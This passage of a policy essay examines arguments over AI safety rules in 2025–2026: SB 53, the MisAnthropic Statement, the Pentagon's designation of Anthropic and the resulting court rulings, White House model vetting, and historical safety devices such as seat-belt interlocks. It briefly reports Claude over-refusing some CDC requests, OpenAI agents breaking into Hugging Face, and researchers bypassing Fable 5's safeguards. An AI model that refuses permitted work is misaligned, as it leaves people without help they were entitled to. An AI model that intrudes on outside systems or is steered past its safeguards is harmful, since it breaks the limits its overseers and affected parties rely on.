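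The exemption is a good answer to the specific charge. Rules favour large companies when compliance costs about the same for everyone. If complying cost $5 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a company that earned $10 million, but only 0.1 per cent of the revenue of one that earned $5 billion. With a threshold of $500 million, that cost could never exceed 1 per cent of a covered company's revenue. SB 53 does suit Anthropic in another way, because it requires something the company already did. But Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar safety frameworks, so the law gives Anthropic little advantage over its main competitors.

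Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the White House post, this time against any agency that would license AI models. Sacks compared such an agency to the DMV, the American office where drivers queue for their licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict food safety rules. The restaurant comparison only partly answers Sacks, since a restaurant can change its menu without waiting for official approval of each dish. A long wait for approval could hurt a small developer far more than a duty to publish documents. Sacks also has a point about open-weight models, since their developers could not comply with a rule requiring them to monitor every user. Amodei says that the rules should leave room for such models, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that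 slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones.

Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks, who came from the technology industry, was being hypocritical, and asked the same about Anthropic, which warned about AI while raising billions to advance it. Anthropic's conduct provides evidence for and against the charge. The company says it gave up considerable revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. But the hidden limit on Fable 5 hampered other AI researchers while Anthropic continued its own research.

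Anthropic's plan to go public strengthened these suspicions. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, observers linked the company's call for an industry-wide slowdown to its valuation. In September a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The company responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

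On 18 November, *The MisAnthropic Statement* brought the critics together. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of "quietly" weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety called the signers a rare coalition. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that they included Nobel and Turing prize winners and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Verdon signed, and so did Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. The physicist Max Tegmark, who also signed, chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose announcement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless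 race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), focuses on the race.

The signers agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved but disagree about what it should do. An accelerationist can sign because Anthropic seeks rules that burden others, while a safety researcher can sign because Anthropic has too few rules for itself. In the polls, most Americans who distrust AI companies' motives also want stricter rules. The statement is therefore poor evidence for the view that AI has too many safeguards. Its charge that Anthropic quietly ended its pledge is also overstated, since Anthropic announced the decision and its reasons in a public post. However, Anthropic had let people believe for years that the pledge was firmer than it was.

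### When caution pays

Companies also sell caution as a form of reliability. A bank whose chatbot serves customers faces the consequences if it gives illegal advice or leaks an account number, so the bank may prefer a model that sometimes refuses too much. In the illustrative table, suppose that customers worth 2 move towards the strict company instead of away from it. If only one company is strict, both then make 11. Each company now makes more by being strict whatever the other does, since it makes 11 instead of 10 if its rival is lax and 12 instead of 11 if its rival is strict.

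Anthropic's growth suggests that strictness about safety doesn't prevent commercial success. Amodei said in October 2025 that the company's annual revenue rate had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, and presented this as compatible with responsible development. By August 2026 the rate had reached $65 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. But the report attributes part of the growth to demand for coding tools. Customers may have bought Claude for its programming and put up with its safeguards, and Anthropic might have grown faster without them.

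OpenAI has also accepted some visible delays for safety. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused parts of its training for two weeks, Kahn reports, and in mid-August some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it added safety controls. This was much more limited than the open-ended pause Anthropic once promised, and it followed a public embarrassment. Still, it shows that a leading company can pause some training without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

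In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also each began letting outside assessors check their work. Anthropic's new policy required outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances, and Williams and Freund complained that the company would in effect be "grading its own homework". Anthropic had argued that no well-established organisations existed to do more.

The value of these assessments depends on what the assessors can see and whether they can publish unwelcome findings. Assessors with enough freedom could provide better evidence than any company statement of whether companies are sincere about safety. They could also ease the competitive problem, because a company willing to keep strict safeguards if its rival does needs to know what the rival is doing and has little reason to take the rival's word for it.

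## How has the view shaped government policy?

Governments can require the outside checks that Anthropic and OpenAI now invite. In 2025 the US government was more interested in removing safety rules, which it regarded as obstacles. By the end of 2026 the same administration was vetting advanced models before release, and six companies had promised it that they would have safety teams and outside auditors. The administration had also blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on two limits the company had set.

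### Clearing away "barriers" in 2025

President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, his *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed American "dominance" in AI.

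Trump's order makes the cost claim by calling existing policies "barriers", and it hints at the motive claim by demanding systems free from "engineered social agendas". It does not name a particular safeguard, estimate any costs, or argue that AI is harmless.

Vice President JD Vance made a fuller case at an international summit in Paris on 11 February. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported his best-known line, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. His examples of harmful regulation included the EU's privacy law and its rules on online content, which are poor guides to what a safety test costs an AI developer.

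Vance also made the authority claim. He said that protecting a child from a predator online was very different from stopping an adult from reading what a government considers misinformation. For the motive claim, he suggested asking who benefits from a safety rule when a "massive incumbent" requests it, according to All Global News' *JD Vance on AI*. The question is sensible, though a law can exempt small companies, as California's SB 53 does. Near the end of the speech, he acknowledged that safety concerns mattered.

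In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security", repeating the argument that safety measures have hidden motives. A year later, his department cited national security when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

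The White House published its action plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The plan mostly argues that safety measures hold back capable systems, and it directs agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding. But it also calls for government tests of whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, so citing it against alignment research is a misreading.

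On the same day, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order rests on the motive claim that developers put a social agenda ahead of accuracy. One of its examples is a real inconsistency, in which a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for other races. A customer may reasonably refuse to buy such a product. But the order's examples concern bias, so they are not evidence against a filter that blocks bomb recipes.

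Trump's allies also tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which set up a team at the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money. The order makes the cost claim about having 50 different sets of rules. It also makes a form of the authority claim, that Washington should decide rather than the states, and accuses some states of forcing bias into models.

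The complaint about 50 sets of rules has some merit, since a small company can find it expensive to comply with many sensible laws that differ in their details. But Congress had not passed a national standard to replace the state laws, so striking them down first would have left gaps.

### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of their dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic let the military use Claude for purposes that its commercial terms forbade, including offensive cyber operations. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. But its terms for the military always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract.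 Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

Over-refusal was a separate and smaller problem. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic worked to unblock them. Nothing in the court record suggests the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

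In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for that kind of warfare. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be legal and still be dangerous.

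Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

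Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. No American company had received one before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

In his announcement, Hegseth challenged Anthropic's authority and its motives. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and dismissed its principles as "corporate virtue-signaling". He did not argue there that Claude could safely wage war on its own.

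The government's written justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court file identified that operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

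Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to him about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." That message is hard to reconcile with the belief that Anthropic might sabotage a war.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly every point. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The government had conceded by then that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also could not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not alter a model or shut it down once the military had it.

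That left only the government's claim that Anthropic's criticism in the press made the company untrustworthy. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The second law, from 2018, has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why. Anthropic shapes the behaviour of every new version of Claude through training, and the judges reasoned that the military could not keep using an old version for ever.

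Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

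CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the majority on similar grounds. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, but its worry is reasonable. On the majority's reading, a satellite company that limits how customers use its images could be a supply-chain risk too.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the two laws define the risk differently. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it had retaliated against a critic, while the appeals judges found that it had excluded a supplier for rejecting an essential contract term.

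Both rulings stand for now, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's ruling.

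### Who may restrain a capable system?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove the officials who decide how the military fights, and courts can overrule them, but neither has much power over a chief executive's private moral judgement. A commander who depends on Claude also needs to know that it will work. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology the mission depends on.

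Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is out of date. If no law yet forbids an AI system from assembling a file on every American from data that is legally for sale, a promise to obey the law doesn't prevent it. Anthropic had also tested Claude and knew how it failed. The company stated its limits openly, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

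The government is right that it should decide how the military fights, and Anthropic said so too. That principle justifies ending a contract, which nobody disputed, but not Hegseth's original ban, which required even a firm that sells boots to the army to stop using Claude in its accounts department. The remaining designation is narrower and easier to defend, although it still labels a company a security risk for refusing a contract term.

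The government also argued in court that the model is unpredictable, which helps Anthropic's case. At a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". If so, the military has good reason not to depend on the model, and equally good reason not to let it kill without supervision.

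People who dislike a company's safeguards can still defend its right to choose them, and several critics of AI restrictions supported Anthropic in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the free-speech group FIRE and from Dean Ball. Ball signed before he had seen Fable 5's hidden limit, which he condemned in June.

### From removing barriers to vetting models

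Trump's June 2026 order set up the voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. But in the same month, Fable 5 was withdrawn and GPT-5.6 was limited. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

A company can legally decline to take part, but it has seen officials take a rival's best model off the market three days after launch, so it has good reason to seek approval before releasing its own.

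The informal system may even be worse for companies than a formal one, such as the "DMV for AI" that David Sacks had warned of. A licensing law would normally provide for deadlines, appeals and published criteria, just as drivers can find out what the DMV's test covers. In early November, however, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

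On 29 September, AI companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, not just machines far cleverer than people, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to a first deadline of 31 December for forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so they may have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check. The accord's value will depend largely on those standards and on what happens to a company that fails an audit.

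### What changed officials' minds?

The best-supported explanation is that the models became much better at hacking. Before Anthropic let outsiders use Mythos in April, it briefed senior officials from several agencies. On 17 April Amodei discussed the model with senior White House officials, and around the same time the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use it. This was less than two months after Trump told every agency to drop Anthropic. The government's new measures, which concern who gets a model and when, are also consistent with a fear of cyberattacks. The order against Fable 5 followed a report that researchers had bypassed its safeguards.

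But officials may have feared the models and also wanted to use them. Thirty days of early access gives the government time to prepare defences and gives intelligence agencies time to find uses for a new model before anyone else has it. The dates are not enough to tell which motive mattered more.

Other explanations are more conjectural. They fit the timing, but that is weak evidence of a cause. The break-ins by AI agents may have helped produce the September accord, but the companies disclosed them only from July, so public alarm can't explain the June order. Polls showing wide support for regulation may have worried Republicans before an election. Sacks, who had led the attack on safety rules, had left his White House post by August.

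Officials may also have changed their minds less than the policy suggests. The 2025 texts never described AI as harmless, and the action plan had already called for security testing. In 2025 and early 2026 the administration attacked limits chosen by Biden, the states, foreign governments and Anthropic, while in June it adopted limits of its own. That is consistent with the authority claim but hard to reconcile with the belief that capable systems need no restraint.

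### The midterm elections

AI companies and their critics spent money on the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Marc Andreessen's investment firm. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

Democrats won both houses by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. But a group's record depends partly on which candidates it picks, and any group that backed mostly Democrats would have looked successful this year.

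According to the same analysis, AI probably did not decide many votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties did campaign on AI, but that they talked about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Anger about electricity bills does not show what a voter thinks of safety classifiers. Transformer still thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would have to sign it.

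### Britain and the European Union

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after Vance's speech. The government said the institute would focus on serious dangers, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or free speech. This was a partial concession to people who regard AI safety as a cover for censorship, but the institute has continued to test the most capable models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

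The EU has made a larger concession, but to the claim that safety measures are costly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the parts of its AI Act that cover high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies would have until December 2027 to comply instead of August 2026, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which is an objection to the timetable and not to the safeguards.

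The delay does not cover the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. American companies therefore already have legal duties in Europe similar to some of their promises to the White House.

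## How were safety devices received in earlier technologies?

The US government first regulated the safety of a machine in 1838, when Congress tried to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. Owners, drivers and factory workers have since complained about valves, seat belts and machine guards much as people now complain about AI safeguards. Most of these devices prevented injuries when people left them in place. But people who resented them had often noticed a real design fault, and a device was more likely to last if engineers made it less of a nuisance.

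### Steamboat boilers

A safety valve lets steam out of a boiler when the pressure gets too high. A weight usually held the valve down, so an engineer who wanted more speed could add weight and let the pressure build. In 1817 a panel in Philadelphia recommended that every steamboat carry two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering. The state legislature ignored the advice, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, a later part of the federal code, includes a punishment for obstructing a safety valve, so lawmakers evidently still thought this was a problem, though it is unclear how many crews did it.

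Racing got much of the blame for steamboat explosions, but Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) call it a debatable cause in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*. Most of the explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the engine's main shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. Crews kept the fire burning so they could leave again quickly. The water level then fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

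Steamboat owners opposed federal rules, and *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) describes serious doubts in Congress about its right to interfere with private property, an early form of the authority claim. In April 1838, the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Within weeks another boat sank after its boiler burst, and a contemporary quoted by Brockmann wrote, "Something must be done, or steam navigation had better never been discovered". Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July.

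The law was weak. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and Stein (1992), in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, calls its rules "loosely worded". But it allowed prosecutors to charge a captain with manslaughter. In *United States v. Farnham* (1853), which concerned a safety valve that the crew had neglected to raise, a federal court in New York held that prosecutors did not have to prove wilful misconduct. The captain was also responsible for the engineer's work, so he could not escape blame by leaving the valve to somebody else.

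A second law, in 1852, went much further. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, it set standards for boiler construction and working pressure and required crews to hold licences. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system. The table averages the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers, where most of the high-pressure boats ran.

| Period | Federal law | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
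|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | None | 54 | 390 |
| 1831–1838 | None until the final months | 20 | 208 |
| 1839–1852 | First law | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | Second law | 2 | 28 |

Travel was getting safer before Congress did anything. After allowing for this trend, Langlois and colleagues find that the 1838 law made no difference but that the 1852 law quickly reduced explosions. Their figures imply 16 explosions and about 240 deaths in 1852, then five explosions and ten deaths in 1853. (The encyclopedia entry puts the toll at more than 700 in just the eight months before the law. Either that number includes other waters or one of the counts is wrong.)

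Opponents of regulation could fairly say that the steamboat industry was improving on its own. One of the main improvements was the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing to the boilers while the boat stood at the dock. A failed bill of 1832 would have forbidden crews to build up steam at a stop without enough water. The pump dealt with the same danger without delaying departure.

Newspaper readers would have struggled to see the improvement. Travel on these rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, so the number of explosions rose from four to 16 even though the risk per mile fell by 90 per cent.

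### A speed limit built into the car

By the mid-1920s, American cars killed people at a higher rate than boilers had in 1852. Langlois and colleagues give about 0.18 deaths per million vehicle-miles for cars and 0.12 per million person-miles for boilers, though the comparison is rough because a car can carry several people. The historian Peter Norton writes in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that many city dwellers saw the driver as a tyrant who took away other people's freedom.

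In June 1922 a committee in Cincinnati announced that it would collect signatures for an ordinance requiring every car in the city to have a "mechanical speed regulating device", or governor, that held it to 25 miles per hour (Cincinnati Magazine, *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati’s Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*). The proposal reached the ballot in 1923. *Traffic Fatalities* (Dawid, 2012) describes residents' outrage at the number of children killed by cars.

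The motor industry campaigned hard against the speed governors, and voters rejected them. Charles Hayes, the president of the Chicago Motor Club, had warned his colleagues that bad publicity about casualties could soon bring legislation. Norton argues that the industry then deliberately changed how Americans thought about streets. People had once blamed the driver of the heavier vehicle for a collision, but they increasingly blamed pedestrians for being in the way. Cincinnati's police began grabbing people who crossed a junction diagonally.

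No city fitted the governors, so nobody measured their effect. They would probably have saved lives, because a car at 25 miles per hour has only about 40 per cent of the kinetic energy it has at 40 miles per hour. But a mechanical governor would have held a Cincinnati driver to 25 on empty country roads as well as crowded streets, so the industry had a reasonable objection as well as a commercial motive. An ordinary speed limit can vary by road, but it works only if drivers obey it.

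### The car that would not start

American regulators later turned to making crashes survivable. From 1968 new cars had to have seat belts, but few people wore them. In cars built from 1968 to 1971, 1 to 6 per cent of drivers wore both the lap and shoulder belts, and another 9 to 16 per cent wore only the lap belt, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). In 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) brought in a light and buzzer to warn unbelted drivers. Drivers silenced the buzzer by tying a knot in the belt or fastening it behind the seat.

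From August 1973, NHTSA therefore required new cars to have an *interlock*, a device that keeps a machine from running until a safety condition is met. The engine would start only if the driver sat down and then pulled out or fastened the belt. NHTSA saw the interlock as a stopgap until carmakers were ready to fit air bags or automatic belts.

It had tested the idea in only one study, in which drivers of rental cars with interlocks wore belts on 56 per cent of trips, not significantly more than the 49 to 51 per cent for two kinds of reminder. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect whichever system they had tried if it were in their own car. The interlock did much better on the road, at least at first. This table shows what observers saw at 138 sites in and around several American cities.

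| Model year | System | Drivers wearing a belt, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | None | 23 |
| 1972 | Light and buzzer | 25 |
| 1973 | Light and buzzer | 28 |
| 1974 | Interlock | 59 |

A larger study in 19 cities found that belt use in the interlock cars was 67 per cent and that the effect faded as more owners learned to disconnect the device.

A columnist for the trade magazine Automotive Fleet accepted that seat belts saved lives but called the seat-belt interlock "overkill" and "a personal invasion of privacy and freedom of choice". The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw says that Congress got more letters complaining about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", when President Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor dismissed. The device was also clumsy, since drivers had to buckle up even to idle the engine or creep along a driveway, and the passenger-seat sensor could register a heavy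 bag as a person.

In October 1974, little more than a year after the seat belt interlock was introduced, Congress forbade NHTSA to require interlocks or any buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. Congress also let owners disable existing interlocks and gave itself 60 days to veto any future air bag standard, according to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars*.

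The eight-second seat-belt reminder that replaced it annoyed almost nobody but had almost no effect. Researchers watched rental cars leave Phoenix airport and found that 13.1 per cent of drivers with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 per cent of those with no reminder. The standard was still in force 30 years later.

The Transportation Research Board also cites a 2002 estimate that each percentage point of belt use saves about 250 lives a year. If that roughly held for earlier decades, an interlock that raised belt use by only ten points, even after widespread tampering, would have saved about 2,500 people a year once every car had one. The complaint about the design was right, but Congress banned the whole approach when it could have asked for a better version.

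Ford built something like a better version in 2000. Its seat belt reminder began about a minute after the official one and chimed for six seconds out of every 36, for up to five minutes. It was harder to ignore than the official reminder, but the car still started.

### The long fight over air bags

In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection in new cars. This could be either air bags or belts that fastened themselves, and it required no action from occupants. In a survey the next year, Americans favoured automatic protection by two to one over policies that would force people to wear belts.

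In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring new cars to have automatic seat belts or air bags. Carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts that owners could detach, so officials argued that the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). It held that even if detachable belts were useless, officials should have considered requiring air bags before abandoning the rule. The Court observed that for nearly a decade the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag", but it sent the question back to the government without requiring air bags itself.

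In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the US transportation secretary, required carmakers to phase in automatic protection unless states covering two-thirds of the population made people wear seat belts. To avoid the requirement, carmakers lobbied energetically for belt laws. The laws did not reach Dole's target in time, so carmakers had to install automatic protection anyway, but by 1992 state belt laws covered 93 per cent of Americans. These laws helped raise observed belt use from 14 per cent in 1984 to 62 per cent in 1992 and 75 per cent in 2002.

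The first automatic seat belts were a failure. Some ran along a motorised track above the door, but the driver still had to fasten a separate lap belt. They were cumbersome and unreliable, and a driver who forgot the lap belt could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. Carmakers soon switched to air bags with ordinary belts, which people liked better, and Congress eventually made air bags compulsory.

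NHTSA estimates that seat belts, the device Americans had once resented most, saved about 147,000 lives between 1975 and 2001. It estimates that air bags, which the industry fought for a decade, saved about 8,400 between 1987 and 2001. The gap is partly because air bags became standard only towards the end of that time, but belts are also much more protective. They cut a front-seat occupant's risk of death in a car crash by about 45 per cent, while air bags alone cut it by about 10 per cent.

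### Florida's helmets and Hong Kong's buses

In July 2000 Florida stopped requiring motorcycle helmets for riders aged 21 and over who had at least $10,000 of medical insurance. Campaigners had argued that adults should decide for themselves which risks to take. Almost every rider wore a helmet before the change, but within a couple of years only about half did.

In Florida, 515 motorcyclists died from 1997 to 1999 and 933 died from 2001 to 2003, an increase of 81 per cent. More people had taken up riding, so the repeal of the helmet law did not cause all of the extra deaths. But deaths also rose relative to the number of registered motorcycles, as one would expect if helmets work.

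This evidence is unusually good because the helmets had not changed. It is a better answer to the claims about harm and cost than to the claim about authority, because a rider may fully understand the risk and still want to take it. The insurance requirement was meant to keep other people from paying for that choice, but $10,000 covers little of the treatment for a serious brain injury.

Hong Kong bus passengers objected to a new seat belt rule before anyone could measure its effect. Shi (2026) reported in *HK suspends bus seat belt regulation, citing 'deficiencies' in law* that from 25 January 2026, seated passengers had to wear a belt where there was one or face a fine of up to HK$5,000 and three months in prison. About 60 per cent of the main operators' buses had belts, and they carried 3.7 million passengers a day (China Daily, 2026). The HK HUB (2026) reported complaints that the belts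 were uncomfortable, that passengers could not reach the stop button, and that many strangers had handled the buckles.

A drafting error stopped the rule. Doreen Kong, a solicitor and former lawmaker, pointed out on 29 January that the text covered only buses registered on or after the day it took effect. Nearly every bus on the road was older, so passengers had been buckling up to obey a law that did not apply to them, according to The Star's *Hong Kong’s bus seat belt saga has all the makings of a good comedy* (2026). The government suspended the rule on 30 January and repealed it on 6 February. The transport minister promised to improve the wording and try again but gave RTHK no timetable.

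The episode shows how little patience people have with a safety rule that seems carelessly made, but it isn't evidence that belts on buses are needless. Passengers who might have got used to the belts learned within five days that officials had not properly checked their own law. Belts are also more of a nuisance on a city bus than in a car, since a passenger may have to get up after two stops.

### Guards that workers bypass

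Factory workers often disable the safety devices that protect them. German accident insurers noticed that many badly injured workers had been using machines with disabled guards. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) collected 940 questionnaires from safety inspectors, company safety specialists and others in metalworking. On average, respondents estimated that just under 37 per cent of guards were disabled permanently or some of the time. The company safety specialists' estimate was lower, at a little under a third.

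Inspectors also examined 202 actual cases of disabled guards. Disabling the guard had taken an average of 12 minutes, and in about three-quarters of cases it needed no special tool or key. Most of the machines were fairly new. In ten cases the manufacturer had supplied the means to bypass its own guard. Nearly 60 per cent of the companies tolerated the practice, and 14 per cent of operators said their employers expected it of them.

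When Apfeld and colleagues asked the larger group for reasons, 43 per cent of the answers concerned saving time or producing more. Operators also wanted to see what the machine was doing, but the guard often blocked their view. Nearly a third of them called the guard harassment and said their machine didn't need one. They rated the danger of working without it at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while the inspectors put it at 4.2.

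Experience can mislead an operator here. Suppose that working without a guard causes an injury once in every 10,000 shifts, and that an operator works 220 shifts a year. The chance of getting through ten years unhurt is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^2,200 ≈ 0.80

Four out of five machine operators would finish a decade uninjured and, from their own experience, have every reason to think the guard pointless. An insurer covering 500 such operators would see about 11 injuries a year. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real difference in viewpoint. Apfeld and colleagues describe how a worker who has seen nothing go wrong a thousand times concludes that nothing ever will. The 202 machines they studied had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, though the missing guard did not necessarily cause each one.

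Operators sometimes had a practical reason to bypass guards, however. Workers had no safe way to do the job with the guard in place on 30 to 40 per cent of the machines whose guards they bypassed for automatic running or for setting up. For example, an operator who has to watch a tool cut metal to adjust it can't see it through a closed steel door. In more than two-thirds of cases, though, an operator who had disabled a guard for one task left it disabled during normal production, when it was no longer in the way.

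KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, recommends in *Machine safety* (2012) that manufacturers remove the reason for tampering by building in safe ways to set up a machine and find faults. A newer survey suggests that design matters. *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, from DGUV, the insurers' present-day federation, reports the views of 839 people questioned between 2020 and 2022. Forty-five per cent said that workers often or constantly bypassed movable guards, such as interlocked doors. Only 15 per cent said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in but don't block the view.

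The respondents estimated that workers bypassed guards on 27 per cent of machines, and most believed that tampering had declined. The 2006 figure was higher, but it was a share of guards rather than machines, so the two can't be compared directly.

### The Therac-25

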